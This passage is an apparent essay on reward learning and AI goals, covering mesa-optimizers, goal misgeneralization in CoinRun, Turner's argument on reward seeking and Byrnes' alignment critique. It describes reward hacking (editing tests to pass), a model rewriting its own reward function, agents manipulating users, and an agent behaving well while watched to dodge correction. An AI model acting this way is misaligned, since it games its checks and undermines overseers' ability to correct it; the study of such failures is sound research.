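Competence doesn't require an internal search. A lookup table with 50,000 stored answers to red-or-blue choices would succeed just by looking up the right entry. Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, one that learns the correct output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer. Their argument about compactness starts to matter as the number of situations grows, because such a table soon becomes too large to store.

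The Sokoban network solves levels it has never seen, so it is much more than a lookup table. In 2025, Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues provided unusually detailed evidence that the network searches through possible paths, which meets the first half of the definition, and it learned to do so from reward.

The evidence for an internal objective is less clear. Something in the network ranks plans, because targets strengthen a path and walls weaken it. One could call this an objective of connecting each box to a target by an open route. However, this objective is spread over many of the filters that draw the paths, and it does not include the penalty for extra steps. So if the network has an objective, that objective differs from the reward used in training.

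Hubinger and colleagues would expect that difference. They argue that training saves an optimizer work by giving it a simpler objective that usually correlates with the base objective. For example, children avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts. If they cared only about reproduction, they would have to work out that a sore toe might slightly reduce their chances of having children twenty years later. Similarly, checking for an open route is easier for the Sokoban network than calculating the expected return.

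An experiment could help settle the matter by changing what the network treats as a target. If editing a small part of its memory made it plan competent routes to some other kind of square, that part would be working as a replaceable objective. If the edit disrupted its planning instead, the goal would probably be inseparable from the search. Even then, the answer might depend on how an optimizer is defined, since Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no precise and general definition exists. They also consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for an agent to have coherent objectives, so it is risky to study a network's goals only by asking whether it is a learned optimizer.

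### Similar abilities, different objectives

Silver and colleagues welcome the idea that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities, because researchers then needn't find one special reward. But if the idea is right, an agent's abilities are weak evidence of its goal.

Suppose an observer is trying to decide between two possible objectives, $g_1$ and $g_2$, after seeing that an agent has a set of abilities $A$. By Bayes' rule,

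$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid A)}{P(g_2 \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid g_1)}{P(A \mid g_2)} \times \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}$$

If both objectives would have led to the same abilities, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the observer learns nothing from those abilities about which objective the agent has. For example, an agent might learn to understand tides, negotiate and run a company whether its objective is to collect pebbles, shells or money.

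Knowing the training reward isn't enough to tell what goal an agent has learned, because the reward depends only on what the agent does. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. If later mazes have blue doors and other red objects, the agent may navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door.

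Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced a failure of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had required the same running and jumping during training, so the agents' performance there could not have shown which goal they had learned.

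The researchers found that placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made this failure less common. Suppose the share is 2%, and an agent that always runs to the end happens to touch the coin in half of those levels. It loses only 1% of the available reward, but that is enough for training to favour going to the coin. Varied levels therefore help to teach the intended goal as well as abilities, provided that the variation separates that goal from its substitutes. Adding new kinds of obstacle while keeping the coin on the right would not have done this.

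The CoinRun experiment shows that an agent can keep its abilities in new situations while failing to pursue the intended goal. This can happen with or without internal search, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate a learned optimizer. The agents may have had only a strong habit of moving right, with no search or representation of a goal.

### Whether agents come to pursue reward itself

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that an agent trained to maximize reward usually won't end up with reward as its goal. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A rubbish-collecting robot of this kind would rather press its own reward button than put rubbish in a bin. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward explicitly or to use search.

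The argument starts from how policy gradients work. If the robot was recognizing rubbish and reaching for it when the reward came, training strengthens the connections that produced this behavior, but it doesn't add a thought about the reward. To the objection that an early robot could already be collecting rubbish for the sake of reward, Turner responds by asking why it wouldn't just as easily be doing so for the sake of seeing a blue wall, if the room happened to be blue.

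One objection to this is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness, but people don't try above all to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward whenever, and only when, rubbish goes in the bin, selection can't favour a robot that seeks reward over one that cares about tidiness.

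Turner also expects a capable agent to protect the goals it already has. A robot that cares about tidiness might predict that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button instead of picking up rubbish, and so choose not to press it. But this assumes that the robot comes to care about tidiness before it discovers the button, and that it can foresee how training would change it.

Some of the disagreement is over what it means to say that reinforcement learning maximizes reward. Researchers who say this often mean only that the training algorithm is designed to find policies with high expected return, which is true but doesn't settle what goals the trained policy has. On this reading, Turner's argument is compatible with the 2021 hypothesis, which is about behaviour that yields high reward and doesn't require the agent to care about reward.

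The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods. An agent that plans by comparing predicted rewards is different because its designers built it to maximize predicted reward. Whether such an agent would press the button depends on what its model predicts will happen. If it has never seen anyone press the button, its training data may not determine that prediction.

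Critics object that the argument fits neither people nor current language models. A language model is pre-trained on a great deal of text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, so thoughts about reward could occur early enough in reinforcement learning to be strengthened. They are at least a more likely starting point than thoughts about blue walls. Turner noted in 2022 that pre-training would change the situation in ways the essay had not analysed. Turner also conceded that training on a very broad set of tasks might strengthen a concern with reward, because reward would be all the tasks had in common.

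The claim that selection can't favour one goal over another also depends on a perfect match between reward and task. Suppose a language model trains on 100 programming problems and gets a reward whenever its program passes the tests. A model that never edits the tests solves 70 problems, including seven of the ten whose tests can be edited. An otherwise identical model that edits the tests whenever it can gets rewarded on all ten, for a total of 73, so training favours it. Training can therefore select against the intended goal, but the second model's goal might be to pass tests rather than to get reward.

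Direct evidence of reward seeking is sparse. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of trials. This counts against the idea that training on reward automatically produces a strong desire for reward. The result can't show why the model tampered in those trials, because different motives can lead to the same action.

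It also matters whether an agent keeps learning after deployment. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training stops before deployment only chooses actions afterwards, whereas people choose actions and learn from feedback at the same time. Silver and Sutton want agents that, like people, do both. Feedback could correct a wrong goal in such an agent, but it could also replace a good goal with a worse one.

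### Enough for capability and enough for safe goals

*Reward is enough* presents the pebble collector that builds a corporation as a success. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley were struck by how closely it resembles the paperclip maximizer, which writers on AI safety use as a warning. An agent rewarded only for pebbles, and able to develop new technology and persuade people to help it, would have no reason to avoid harming people unless the harm reduced the number of pebbles.

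As a remedy, Vamplew and colleagues propose giving the agent separate rewards for its task and for other things people care about, such as safety and the law, along with a function that sets the trade-off between them. Suppose one route across a beach yields 10 pebbles and disturbs two people, while another yields 7 pebbles and disturbs nobody. If each disturbance counts as much as one pebble, the first route scores 8 and the second 7, so the agent takes the first. If people decide that a disturbance should count as much as two pebbles, the first route's score falls to 6 and the second becomes the better choice. An agent that has learned the two quantities separately can switch routes at once, and can explain its choice by citing the three pebbles it gave up. Vamplew and colleagues consider this flexibility important because public attitudes can change quickly.

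This would be useful even for an agent with a good scalar reward, but it is less clear that it would make a powerful agent safe. Someone still has to list the objectives and measure them, and an agent could learn a substitute for each one. Even with separate rewards for reaching the coin and avoiding enemies, the CoinRun agents could have learned to move right rather than seek the coin, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

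Byrnes, who in 2021 questioned whether reward was enough to train a brain, is much less doubtful about what reinforcement learning will eventually be able to do. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents could become superhuman by learning mainly from experience, but disagrees with their plan for controlling these agents. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from measurements of the world, depending on what the user asks for. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly.

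Byrnes objects that an agent could score well on a reward based on measurements such as step counts in terrible ways, such as forcing the user to exercise or attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. Adding feedback on the user's satisfaction doesn't solve the problem, because an agent could threaten or manipulate the person who gives it. If every available combination of measurements rewards something dangerous, a better way to choose among them won't help. Silver, in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, presents human feedback as a promising direction and says he doesn't claim to have the answers.

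If Turner is right, a list of bad ways to maximize a reward doesn't directly predict what a trained agent will do, since the agent may not be trying to maximize the reward. Besides using such a list, Byrnes argues that an actor–critic agent that plans ahead evaluates its plans with its learned value function, which can disagree with the reward in new situations. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug even though their brains would find it rewarding, because they value not becoming addicts. This is sensible for a person, but a designer might not want an agent to protect its own values from its reward function. The error in the reward and the error in what the agent learns could in theory cancel out, but Byrnes sees no reason to expect this.

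Self-supervised prediction doesn't provide good goals either. An agent that watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that he wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it. Byrnes argues that this knowledge gives the agent no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. Language models are a partial exception, because pre-training turns what they observe directly into what they do, so a model that learns to predict kind replies also learns to write them. Byrnes takes the apparent kindness of today's language models as some real evidence about them, but expects an agent that learned mainly from its own experience to be indifferent to people unless its reward gave it a reason to care.

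Text pre-training is a source of human-like behaviour as well as an efficient way to acquire knowledge. If an agent learned everything from its own experience, as Sequoia says Silver's company intends, its designers would lose that source and would have to produce the behaviour through the reward. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists, since human brains seem to have one that makes compassion feel worthwhile, but he thinks nobody knows how it works.

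Nobody has yet built an agent of the kind Silver and Sutton describe, so the prediction that such agents would be callous rests on reasoning about algorithms and on comparisons with people. Designers now deal with bad behaviour by switching an agent off, changing its reward or its training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by behaving well while its designers are watching, so early success wouldn't settle whether the prediction is right. An agent would need planning and social intelligence to do this, and according to the 2021 paper, reward should produce both.
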